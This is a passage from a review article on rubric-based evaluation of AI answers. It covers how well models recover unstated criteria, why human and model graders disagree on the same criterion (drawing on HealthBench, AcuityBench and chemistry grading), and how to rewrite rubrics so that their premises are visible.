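Most graders stayed below about 85% accuracy even with the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which they misapplied it:

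- **Treating a requirement as optional.** A rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one answer didn't provide this, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.
- **Changing the priorities.** A rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The grader found that both answers failed on the quarterback, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria overall.
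- **Inventing a tiebreaker.** Two answers about hydration met every criterion. The grader chose one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" better, which wasn't in the rubric.
- **Refusing to reject.** In another comparison on the SQL request, one answer attempted the conversion but didn't compile. The other compiled, but its conversion logic consisted only of comments. The grader chose the second because it compiled.

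The first case is a plain error because the grader ignored its own finding, but the others are less clear. The human rubrics had no weights, so counting criteria was a natural way to apply the quarterback rubric. In the hydration case, the prompt required the grader to choose A or B, with no option for a tie, so choosing between two answers that met every criterion required a reason from outside the rubric. The study acknowledges that weights, or a distinction between binding and optional criteria, could help.

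### Does the gap measure what models fail to recover?

*RubricBench* concludes that models can apply good criteria but struggle to work them out. Its experiments support this for difficult cases, but the 26-point gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

One reason is how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if the rejected answer looked better on the surface (for example, if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one), or if models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when judging it. This is why GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek scored well below 50% with no rubric. On a more typical set of pairs, a grader might choose correctly 80% of the time without a rubric, so even the best possible rubric could add only 20 percentage points.

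A deeper problem is that people supplied both the rubrics and the preferences. Annotators couldn't fit their criteria to the winning answer because the answers were hidden, but they may still have shared assumptions with the people who chose it. For example, both groups might believe that an assistant should ask for a missing interest rate, while the person with 120,000 to save might prefer a rough figure. The human rubric would then predict the label well without being any closer to what the user wanted. *RubricBench* has no independent measure of what each task required, so it can't show whether human rubrics predict the labels because they capture those requirements or because they reflect shared assumptions.

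The results for coding, science and mathematics partly answer this objection, because these subjects usually leave less room for differences in taste and the gaps are still 29 and 19 points. But an annotator who writes a rubric for a mathematics problem may include the correct answer. The grader would then do better because it had an answer key, rather than because the rubric spelled out an unstated requirement.

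It is also unclear how well a second person would have done. The study doesn't report how much the two annotators' drafts overlapped before the reviewer merged them, so there is no human figure to compare with the 26% to 54%. The 93.9% endorsement that Akyürek and colleagues obtained from independent experts can't serve as one, because approving a criterion is much easier than thinking of it.

These doubts also matter for *Rubricon* (2026), which uses the preference labels from *RubricBench* to test newer rubric generators. A generator could score higher on that test by learning the annotators' shared assumptions, which would help it predict their preferences but isn't the same as understanding a particular user.

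### Looking for unstated criteria on the web

If a model can't work out the requirements from the request alone, it can look for advice on the task. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for writing tasks. The paper defines an implicit criterion as a desirable property that is specific to the request but not stated by the user. For an academic talk about coffee and research productivity, one such criterion might be a compelling opening or a focus on big-picture questions.

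The system first turns the request into general questions, such as "What are the key components of an academic talk?" It searches the web for each question, rates the pages for expertise and relevance, and extracts advice from the best five. Finally, it combines the advice into criteria, rewrites them to suit the request, and ranks them.

The resulting criteria were less obvious than those from other methods, but people also found them less useful. The annotators judged whether the request obviously implied each criterion, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 3:

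| Source of criteria | Judged obvious | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the request into parts | 0.96 | 2.94 |
| Asking a model for 30 criteria | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| Web search | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| People | 0.73 | 2.69 |

As one would expect, a criterion that goes further beyond the request is more likely to be something the user doesn't care about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers initially met 73% of the human criteria but only 51% of those from the web. Some failures were real shortcomings that the model could fix when asked. Others came from unreasonable criteria, such as a requirement for charts when the model couldn't produce them.

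Web advice works better as a supplement to a model's own criteria than by itself. Across three datasets, a model asked for 60 criteria covered 69% of the human ones, and criteria from the web covered 50%. A combined list, about as long as the model's, covered 74%. These figures aren't comparable with those from *RubricBench*, because Wadhwa and colleagues counted a human criterion as covered if one or more generated criteria together implied it. They also warn that the human lists are incomplete and shouldn't serve as a gold standard.

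Models can also find unstated requirements in rubrics that experts have written for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a small model missed many of the detailed clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics, and that showing it rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics more like the physicians'. The best results came from versions that didn't reason before writing. Perhaps matching a physician's rubric depends more on knowing what physicians usually ask for than on thinking through the case. But some of the similarity measures compare wording, so imitating the physicians' phrasing may also raise the scores.

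### Finding a criterion and knowing that it matters

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) argue that models can already find most of the right criteria but can't identify which ones to keep. They studied due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a business deal. Their system read each task's instructions and documents and searched them in several ways, such as following each contract provision or tracing a company across documents. It then pooled all the criteria it had generated.

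On four test tasks, the pools held between 336 and 478 criteria and covered 87.6% of those in expert rubrics. A usable rubric has to be much shorter, so the researchers compared two ways of choosing from the same pool. The first used a ranking the system could produce without the expert rubric. The second used the expert rubric to pick, at each step, the criterion that added the most coverage.

| Criteria kept | Coverage without the expert rubric | Coverage using the expert rubric |
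|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

At 60 criteria, the difference is 52.7 percentage points. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that ranking is the bottleneck, but their ranking method was crude. It scored each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so it favoured requirements that the system had generated many times in slightly different words. An important requirement that appeared only once would rank low. Choosing criteria as a set, with a penalty for overlap, might remove much of the difference.

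Treating generation and ranking as separate abilities is also a problem, because a system that listed every conceivable requirement would achieve perfect coverage without understanding the task. Recovering a premise means recognizing that the task supports it over its rivals, and a system that produces about 400 candidates still has most of that selection to do. On this view, the low coverage at 60 criteria measures recovery better than the 87.6% does.

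Still, coverage depends on more than the size of the pool. New ways of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 points each, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5 points. This fits the finding in *RubricBench* that sampling more rubrics doesn't help much.

Some of the expert criteria were hardly implicit. One required the executive summary to include a contract value of $43.2 million, a figure specific to that deal. Finding it takes careful reading, whereas no document contains the answer to the savings question. The study is also small, and the same model generated the criteria and judged whether they matched the expert ones, with no human check.

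### Do different models arrive at the same rubric?

If a task supports a criterion, a model should usually find it again on a second attempt. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each of a set of coding tasks. When graders scored the same code repeatedly, their scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as within a single rubric. The three sets of rubrics were almost equally good on average at separating good code from bad, so none was clearly the wrong one, but the score for any particular piece of code depended partly on which rubric the model happened to write.

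Different models disagree even more. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the average correlation between evaluators' scores was only 0.22 to 0.25 when each evaluator wrote its own rubric, compared with about 0.59 when they used identical ones. Much of the agreement between model graders may therefore come from the shared rubric. With more subject knowledge, the evaluators agreed more on education and academic writing but less on literature, which suggests that they had different standards and weren't just making random errors.

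*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether a rubric written by one model works for another. It used GER-Eval, a framework in which models write rubrics and then apply their own or each other's. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. For casual dialogue, the ICC was 0.73 to 0.81 with criteria written by Llama 3.3 and 0.40 to 0.78 with criteria written by GPT-4o. For summaries of biomedical papers, the ICC was below 0.2 on every criterion.

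Siro and colleagues take this to mean that rubrics don't transfer well when grading requires specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the generated rubrics may not be the cause, because the same models' scores for biomedical summaries had a correlation of at most 0.30 with human scores even with human rubrics. These were also older models, so newer ones may do better.

An ICC can also be low because the answers all receive similar scores. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, gives an example from Taiwanese national exams. On questions with little or no official marking guidance, the ICC was 0.466, compared with more than 0.94 on the others. Graders differed by about as many marks on these questions as on most others, but the ICC was low because they gave every answer nearly the same mark. The biomedical results may have a similar cause. GPT-4o gave the same score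 with and without examples 92% of the time, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.53, as one would expect if most summaries scored alike.

### Grading with no rubric or answer key

Lin also tested what graders can work out for themselves by removing parts of the marking guidance. Six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers to 12 exam questions under three conditions:

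| Guidance | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points out of 100 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points out of 100 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the graders had the official answer. Without either, they became less consistent and more generous. On the five questions that had separated strong answers from weak ones, the median spread of scores fell to 68% of its original size without the official answer. The spread fell furthest, to between 30% and 36%, on questions whose answers a grader could only check against the official one. It didn't shrink on one mathematics question and one civics question, where a grader could work out the answer for itself. More reasoning started to help once the official answer was gone, though graders that reasoned more still drifted from the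 scores they had given with full guidance.

This suggests that a model grader can do without written guidance only when the question itself determines the answer and the grader can find it. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own idea of a good answer, which tends to be too lenient.

An official answer can also convey premises that no criterion states. If the savings question came with an official answer that asked for the interest rate, a grader could see that a calculation at 3% wasn't what the examiner wanted. The grader still couldn't tell whether the examiner would also accept an answer that asked for the rate and gave some examples.

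Lin's results may not extend far beyond exams with definite answers. No human markers took part, so the study shows that the graders agreed with the official answers and each other, but not that they would agree with an examiner. The essay results are especially hard to interpret because the six models' scores were within 4 points of each other on a 100-point scale. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart.

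## Why do human and model graders disagree about the same criterion?

Examiners and model graders often reach different verdicts on the same answer, and so do pairs of examiners. There are at least four possible causes. In the fever example, two graders might split on "says when to seek urgent care" for any of these reasons:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
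| Slip | One grader overlooks a sentence about warning signs | The grader changes the verdict when grading the same answer again |
| Severity | Both graders want specific warning signs and the answer gives one, which satisfies only the more lenient grader | One grader passes fewer answers than the other on most criteria |
| Reading | One grader accepts any advice to get help, while the other requires specific signs | Both graders repeat their verdicts, and the split disappears once the criterion says which reading applies |
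| Background knowledge | The answer mentions a rash that does not fade under pressure, and only one grader knows that this can signal meningitis | The split disappears once both graders know the missing fact |

Some of these are harder to separate than others. Suppose grader $g$ marks criterion $k$ as met for answer $a$ when

$$x_{gk}(a) + \varepsilon \ge t_g$$

Here $x_{gk}(a)$ is how fully the answer meets the criterion as that grader understands it, $t_g$ is the grader's threshold, which reflects severity, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that changes each time and includes slips. How a grader reads the criterion and what the grader knows both affect $x_{gk}(a)$. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher has to change one without the other, for example by telling both graders what the rash means without changing the criterion. Most studies collect one verdict per grader on each answer,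 which is too little to separate all four causes.

### What trained raters do with a criterion

Researchers in language testing studied this problem long before AI developers adopted rubrics. Lumley (2002) asked in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* what the criteria "really mean to the raters". Lumley's *Assessing second language writing* describes four experienced raters who thought aloud while scoring 24 texts by adults learning English. The raters formed a complex, intuitive impression of each text and then struggled to reconcile it with the wording of the rating scale.

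If raters work this way, the words of a criterion may influence a score less than one would expect from the marking form. Lumley concludes that raters need training to produce reliable scores. Training presumably gives them shared habits for cases the scale doesn't cover, and a model that receives only the scale won't have those habits. But Lumley studied only four raters and advises caution in interpreting what people say when they think aloud.

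Erdosy (2001) notes that raters vary even when told to use the scale's descriptions, so they may not all be measuring the same thing. Erdosy quotes an earlier researcher's remark that raters, unlike computers, don't apply one fixed grid to every essay, but model graders don't share a fixed grid either.

### How physicians disagree on HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Each case consisted of one answer and one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met in 77% of all verdicts, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only about 0.36.

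HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model grader. It attributes disagreement to many factors, including ambiguous criteria, different specialties and different tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each source contributes. Their statistical model attributes 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician graded the case and 15.8% to which criterion applied. They interpret the residual 81.8% as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus random inconsistency.

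That interpretation overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised. A rough correction is possible. If each physician has a probability $q$ of passing a case, two physicians disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, while the variance of a single verdict is $q(1-q)$. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the variation within cases, and its share of the total is

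$$\frac{0.225 / 2}{0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.64$$

About 64% of the variation is disagreement over the same case. Severity explains 2.4% of the total variation, which is only about 4% of that disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so a few bad criteria don't account for most of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for value judgments, but wording explained about 1% of the variation. All 34 were "consensus" criteria, however, and are probably clearer than most.

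The evidence on background knowledge is weak. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed roughly as often as those who graded outside it, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. These inferences were often uncertain, so the test could have missed a real effect.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern concerns what the user left out. Other physicians had already labelled some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the labels:

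| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians may fill gaps with different premises about the context, such as the age of a child whose parent didn't mention it. That could explain the result, since two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can both check whether the answer mentions it.

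The comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant, so differences in criteria between conversations could account for part of the gap. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this is because each label covers a whole conversation, while a missing fact may matter for only some criteria.

Slips may account for much of the remaining disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell from the data whether a disagreement was an oversight or a considered difference of opinion. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at biopsies with borderline cell changes repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

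Slips are a less likely explanation for disagreement when more graders rate each case. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 20 emergency physicians rate how urgently patients needed care, on a scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Five physicians rated each case independently and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. Of the 667 cases, 450 had high agreement, with an alpha of 0.863, and 217 had almost none, with an alpha of 0.041. The researchers sorted the cases by agreement, so the two alphas were bound to differ, but the low-agreement group was strikingly large, at about a third of the cases. One physician's slip would usually still leave a clear majority among the five, so many of these splits probably reflect different judgments about the patient.

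This disagreement would carry over to a criterion such as "recommends the right level of care." Physicians could read the criterion the same way and fully understand the answer, yet grade it differently because they would have sent the patient to different places.

### A missing rule in a chemistry exam

A human and a model can also disagree because the human knows a marking rule that the rubric omits. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with those of teaching assistants on college chemistry answers. The model and the assistants agreed on 97% of 32 answers about whether the student had said that an inner electron feels a higher core charge. They agreed on only 16% for another criterion on the same question, "partially explains" the relationship between potential energy and ionisation energy. The kappa for that criterion was −0.385, much worse than chance.

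Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this disagreement to a known difficulty with partial credit. A more specific explanation is that the rubric also had a criterion for a full explanation, worth two points instead of one, and the teaching assistants gave the partial mark only to students who hadn't earned the full one. A model that judges the "partially explains" criterion without considering the other could reasonably pass a student who explained everything.

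The published scores support this account. The weights of the question's eight criteria add up to about 8.9, but no student scored above 7.9, which is the total without the partial-credit criterion. On a second question with the same pair of criteria and the same apparent ceiling, the model agreed with the teaching assistants about the partial-credit criterion for only 45% of answers. Changing the criterion to "partially but not fully explains" probably would have helped, but more careful grading wouldn't have.

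### Two models with different thresholds

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were the two model graders that Rao and Callison-Burch compared on AI-written research reports, with no human verdicts involved. The models disagreed on 600 of 2,793 pairs of verdicts, which covered reports from three systems. Rao and Callison-Burch used keywords to sort the criteria into types, some of which overlap:

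| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative threshold | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention of a topic | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| List of items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The disagreement rate for critical analysis is the more reliable of the two high rates. These criteria concern strengths, limitations or the quality of an assessment, and the models disagreed on them 27.9% of the time, against 20.0% for all other criteria combined. The rate for quantitative thresholds comes from only 10 criteria, each applied to three systems. Even if those 30 pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 55%, so the true rate could be close to the average.

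Differences in severity mattered much more here than among the HealthBench physicians. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in the other 148. To lower Gemini's pass rate to Sonnet's, 304 of Gemini's "met" verdicts would have to change to "not met". Even if every change removed a disagreement, 296 would remain, so a difference in severity can explain at most about half of the disagreements.

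The models also agreed least on reports from the highest-scoring system, with a kappa of 0.398, compared with 0.654 for the lowest-scoring one. Perhaps strong reports contain more borderline cases than weak ones, whose failures are often obvious. The data has no reference labels, so it can't show which model applied the better threshold.

### "No overlooked flaws"

Some criteria leave graders to decide what to look for. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and graded each plan on 10 rubric items. The grader counted an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines.

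Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. Their agreement depended heavily on the guideline:

| Guideline | Kappa between pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Handles all criteria in the item | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Detailed, specific solution | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Well-justified rationale | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| No overlooked flaws | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| No ethical issues | 0.18 to 0.25 |

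The kappa in the last row is misleading. The models agreed on about 90% or more of those verdicts, but almost every plan passed, so chance agreement was also very high. The low kappa for overlooked flaws is more informative because raw agreement there was only 58% to 70%.

A grader applying that guideline has to think of possible flaws, check whether the plan has them, and decide which are serious enough to count. Graders will find different flaws if their knowledge differs, and will disagree about which flaws count if their thresholds for seriousness differ. Showing each grader the flaws the other found could separate these causes. If a grader accepts that a flaw it missed is serious, it either lacked the knowledge to find it or slipped, but if it recognises the flaw and considers it minor, the graders disagree about severity.

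### When models are stricter than experts

Goel and colleagues also compared the models with three machine learning experts for each of 100 research goals. The models agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts judged an item unsatisfied, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most judged it satisfied. Kappas between the individual models and the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.25.

Such low figures suggest that models and experts were looking for different things, but strictness alone can produce them. Suppose an expert passes 80 of 100 items and a model passes only 30, all of which the expert also passed. The two might rank the items identically. They still agree on only 50 verdicts, chance agreement is 0.38, and kappa is

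$$\kappa = \frac{0.50 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 0.19$$

In the published results, GPT-5's kappa with the experts was 0.097 on plans from the trained model. The kappa would have been only about 0.12 even if GPT-5 had rejected every item the experts rejected, because it also rejected most of the items they approved.

But the two groups may have disagreed about what "satisfied" meant. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, while the models were instructed to fail an item if the plan violated any guideline. Goel and colleagues think the two groups probably interpreted partly met items differently. When one group uses a stricter definition, it can look like a harsher grader. Having both groups grade by the same rule would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

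### Does a model hide the choice it makes?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines *ambiguity collapse* as what happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The paper illustrates this with an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible contains passages that gesture toward sex acts, but a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't show that it is a borderline case.

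Courts and professional bodies also settle ambiguous terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ from these institutions because a model can apply one interpretation at enormous scale and users often treat its output as final. A model's interpretation also generally lacks the identifiable authors, published reasons and chance to appeal that usually come with an institution's decision.

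They are concerned partly because the choice may depend on values. They cite research in which models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some conceptions of fairness require recognising them. If a rubric requires an answer to be unbiased, a model grader could fail a defensible answer because of a view of fairness that the rubric's author never chose, while appearing to apply the rubric neutrally.

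Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign that a rule has several reasonable readings, but they also warn that agreement could be worse because it creates a false consensus. If both outcomes fit the argument, comparing models can't show whether they have settled on one reading of an ambiguous rule. Showing that requires independent evidence that competent people read the case differently.

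In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on the 217 medical urgency cases that had divided the physicians, sampling each model five times per case. No model closely matched the spread of the physicians' judgments, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. Running one model repeatedly would therefore misrepresent how much experts disagree. The models were judging patients instead of applying a rubric, but a model grader would face the same problem on a criterion about the right level of care.

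### The case for one disclosed reading

Human graders often each interpret a criterion in their own way, where a model would apply a single reading. Physicians who grade separately don't negotiate what a criterion means, and on HealthBench they disagree on more than a fifth of cases. If only one physician graded each answer, the scores in those cases would depend on which physician it was. Applying one reading to every answer avoids this unfairness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

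If several graders make unrelated mistakes, some of the errors cancel out in an average, but a mistaken reading applied consistently skews every score in the same direction. Disagreement between two physicians is also evidence that a case may be ambiguous, which a single model's "met" doesn't provide.

Disclosing how a grader reads the criterion reduces both problems, because people can then challenge that reading. The disclosure has to come before grading, since the reasons a model gives with its verdict are unreliable. Even then, models may apply the same written rule differently. The three models that Goel and colleagues compared used the same written guidelines but had a kappa of only 0.37 to 0.42 on whether plans satisfied rubric items.

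For the fever criterion, disclosure would probably be enough. Requiring "at least one specific warning sign" is stricter than some physicians would choose, but it applies equally to every answer, and a physician who objects can say why. For a criterion such as "unbiased", disclosure alone wouldn't make the choice legitimate, because the people affected may reasonably want a say in which conception of fairness the grader applies.

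## How can a rubric be written so that its premises are visible?

Disclosing how a grader reads a criterion only works if somebody has noticed that the criterion can be read in more than one way. The author often hasn't, because the intended reading seems obvious to them. So it helps if the author, or preferably someone else, tests the rubric for other readings before grading starts.

### Tests for hidden premises

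*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, from the data company Snorkel AI, sorts rubric defects into nine types. The researchers built the list over four rounds, using 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Six of the defects involve unstated premises:

| Defect | Test | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Does the rubric explain words such as "clear" with a checklist, threshold, example or decision rule? | Meaning |
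| Misalignment | Does a criterion assume a jurisdiction, audience or tool that the prompt doesn't mention, or grade a different task? | Context |
| Rigidity | Does a criterion insist on one method or format when others would satisfy the prompt? | Context |
| Missing criteria | List everything the prompt requires. Does some criterion cover each item? | Coverage |
| Hackability | Could a poor answer easily get full marks? | Coverage |
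| Miscalibrated weighting | How much of the score can an answer keep after failing a core requirement? | Trade-off |

None of the nine types deals directly with implied content, so a rubric could pass every test and still leave the grader to decide whether "act if he gets worse" counts as a warning. The closest type, "ungrounded verification", covers rubrics that ask for a correct answer without listing its acceptable variants.

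Fixing one defect can cause another. The guide recommends replacing vague words with things a grader can check, and its model rubric for "a professional email declining a meeting" gives two points for declining and proposing another time. The prompt never asked for another time, so the rubric fails the guide's own test for misalignment, which looks for deliverables that nobody requested.

To test whether measurements could reveal a rubric's defects, the researchers made 720 damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics, mostly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite criteria. They scored every rubric on 17 measures, several of which relied on a panel of five "experts" simulated by GPT-5.5. A simple statistical classifier then used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight defects a damaged copy had. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8,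 which read the rubrics and named the defect directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

The comparison favours the classifier, which was given the change in each measure from the undamaged original. Opus 4.8 didn't have the original, and neither does someone checking a new rubric. This matters most for missing criteria, because deleting criteria showed up mainly as a lower item count. An author can't learn much from an item count without a complete rubric to compare it with.

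Opus 4.8 may still be useful as a first screen for unwarranted assumptions. It caught every rubric with an injected misalignment, but about two-thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned had some other defect or none. It rated only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of the undamaged rubrics may already have had real flaws, since the guide found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. The experiment tested only the detection of defects, so it doesn't show that repairing them makes grading more accurate.

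### Rewriting the fever rubric

The fever rubric has three criteria: "explains how to work out the right dose" (weight 5), "says when to seek urgent care" (weight 3) and "is concise" (weight 2). Each kind of premise needs a different fix. The medical details below are only illustrative.

"Concise" is the easiest to fix, because the author can replace it with a limit of 200 words. The 180-word answer that two graders would have scored differently now passes, and a program can count the words. The limit is arbitrary, but it is visible, so anyone who disagrees with it can argue for another.

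The best way to give the dose criterion context is to add the child's age and the medicine to the question. If the question has to stay as the parent wrote it, the criterion can accept any answer that asks for those details or tells her to follow the dose on the label for her son's age or weight. A note at the top of the rubric won't always be enough. The grader in *Rubricon*, for example, sees only the answer and one criterion, so the criterion itself must contain everything needed to judge it. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, applies the same principle to correct answers. Its criteria include the correct value, as in "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", because a grader given only "Calculates the length of side AB" would still need the correct length to judge the answer.

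For urgent care, the author has to write an inference rule. A general rule that accepts whatever is "directly implied" would let strict and lenient graders disagree, so the criterion should explicitly resolve the likely dispute. It can require at least one specific warning sign, accept everyday synonyms, and specify that "if he gets worse" is not enough.

The author also has to declare a trade-off. Suppose she decides that urgent care matters at least as much as the dose, and the dose at least as much as length. Swapping the weights for urgent care and the dose fits that order. A long answer that covers only the dose now scores 0.3, and a short one that covers only urgent care scores 0.7, whereas both used to score 0.5. The order still leaves some comparisons open, such as the one between a long answer that covers only urgent care and a short one that covers only the dose. These two tie,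 so a grader asked to choose between them should be able to return "undetermined".

Finally, the rubric needs criteria for what a response must not contain. The author can name leftover antibiotics and aspirin, but she can't list every piece of bad advice. She can cover the rest with a last criterion that relies on an expert's judgment.

| Rewritten criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names at least one specific warning sign, such as laboured breathing or a stiff neck, and tells the parent to get medical help if it appears. Everyday synonyms count. "If he gets worse" does not. | 5 |
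| Asks for the medicine and the child's age or weight, or tells the parent to follow the dose on the label for his age or weight. | 3 |
| Has at most 200 words. | 2 |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics or aspirin. | −5 |
| Gives other advice that a paediatrician would tell the parent not to follow. A paediatrician decides. | −5 |

The original answer explained the dose briefly and said "act if he gets worse". A strict grader gave it 0.7 and a lenient one gave it 1.0. If its dose advice was to follow the label, both graders should give it 0.5 under the revised rubric, where the score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights. They agree because the rubric's author has made a decision that she previously left to them. A physician who thinks "act if he gets worse" is good enough will find the new score too low, but can now point to the sentence in the rubric that lowered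 it.

### Do definitions and examples help?

Concrete wording seems to make human graders more consistent. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* reports that agreement between raters improved by 30% in the best case after changes such as asking for "the required concept" and "two supporting details". Raters who agree more may still be measuring the wrong thing.

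For model graders, it is more useful to ask whether an edit brings their scores closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using student essays and answers to written instructions. They used existing human scores and changed only the rubrics given to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put every pair of answers in the same order and 0 when their orderings are unrelated.

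The edited essay rubrics added context and three example essays with the scores people had given them. GPT-4o's agreement with people was higher on all 13 essay criteria, by 0.01 to 0.11, than when it graded each criterion separately without these additions. Llama's agreement rose on five criteria, stayed the same on one and fell on seven, three of them by a statistically significant amount. The study's general conclusion that examples and context raise agreement therefore holds for one of its two models.

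On the instruction-following answers, the examples made little difference to either model. This may be because they came from other tasks with different criteria, whereas the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded. Examples can show a grader what standard people apply only if the grader can use that standard on the new answer.

Explaining a rubric's scored examples may also help. The original rubrics for overall essay quality came with 10 to 18 scored examples, and Huynh and colleagues cut the number to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people then fell on the two essay questions whose examples had included explanations, and rose slightly on the third, whose examples had none. The rubrics also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

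Sending each criterion in a separate call had a much larger effect on the instruction-following task. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with separate calls but 0.167 when it judged all the criteria together, apparently because it then answered "yes" too readily. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no effect from separate grading on medical answers, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the task.

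### When a model fills in the details

Having a model expand a short rubric saves people the time of writing definitions. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, tested this kind of elaboration as well as human-written examples. According to Han and Kim's summary of the results in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), concrete examples helped, but elaboration by a model made agreement with people worse.

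*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using a rubric. The simplest gave the grader the original rubric in one call. The second had a model expand the rubric with a persona, decision procedures and edge cases. The third split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, the fourth had the grader judge each item on an expert's list separately, and the fifth used software to optimise the prompt on synthetic examples.

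The table shows each method's average error across five models, calculated from the published results. An error of 10% means the grader's score was typically a tenth of the scale away from the experts' score.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Expanded by a model | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
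| Split into subcriteria | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Expert's items judged separately | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Optimised prompt | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

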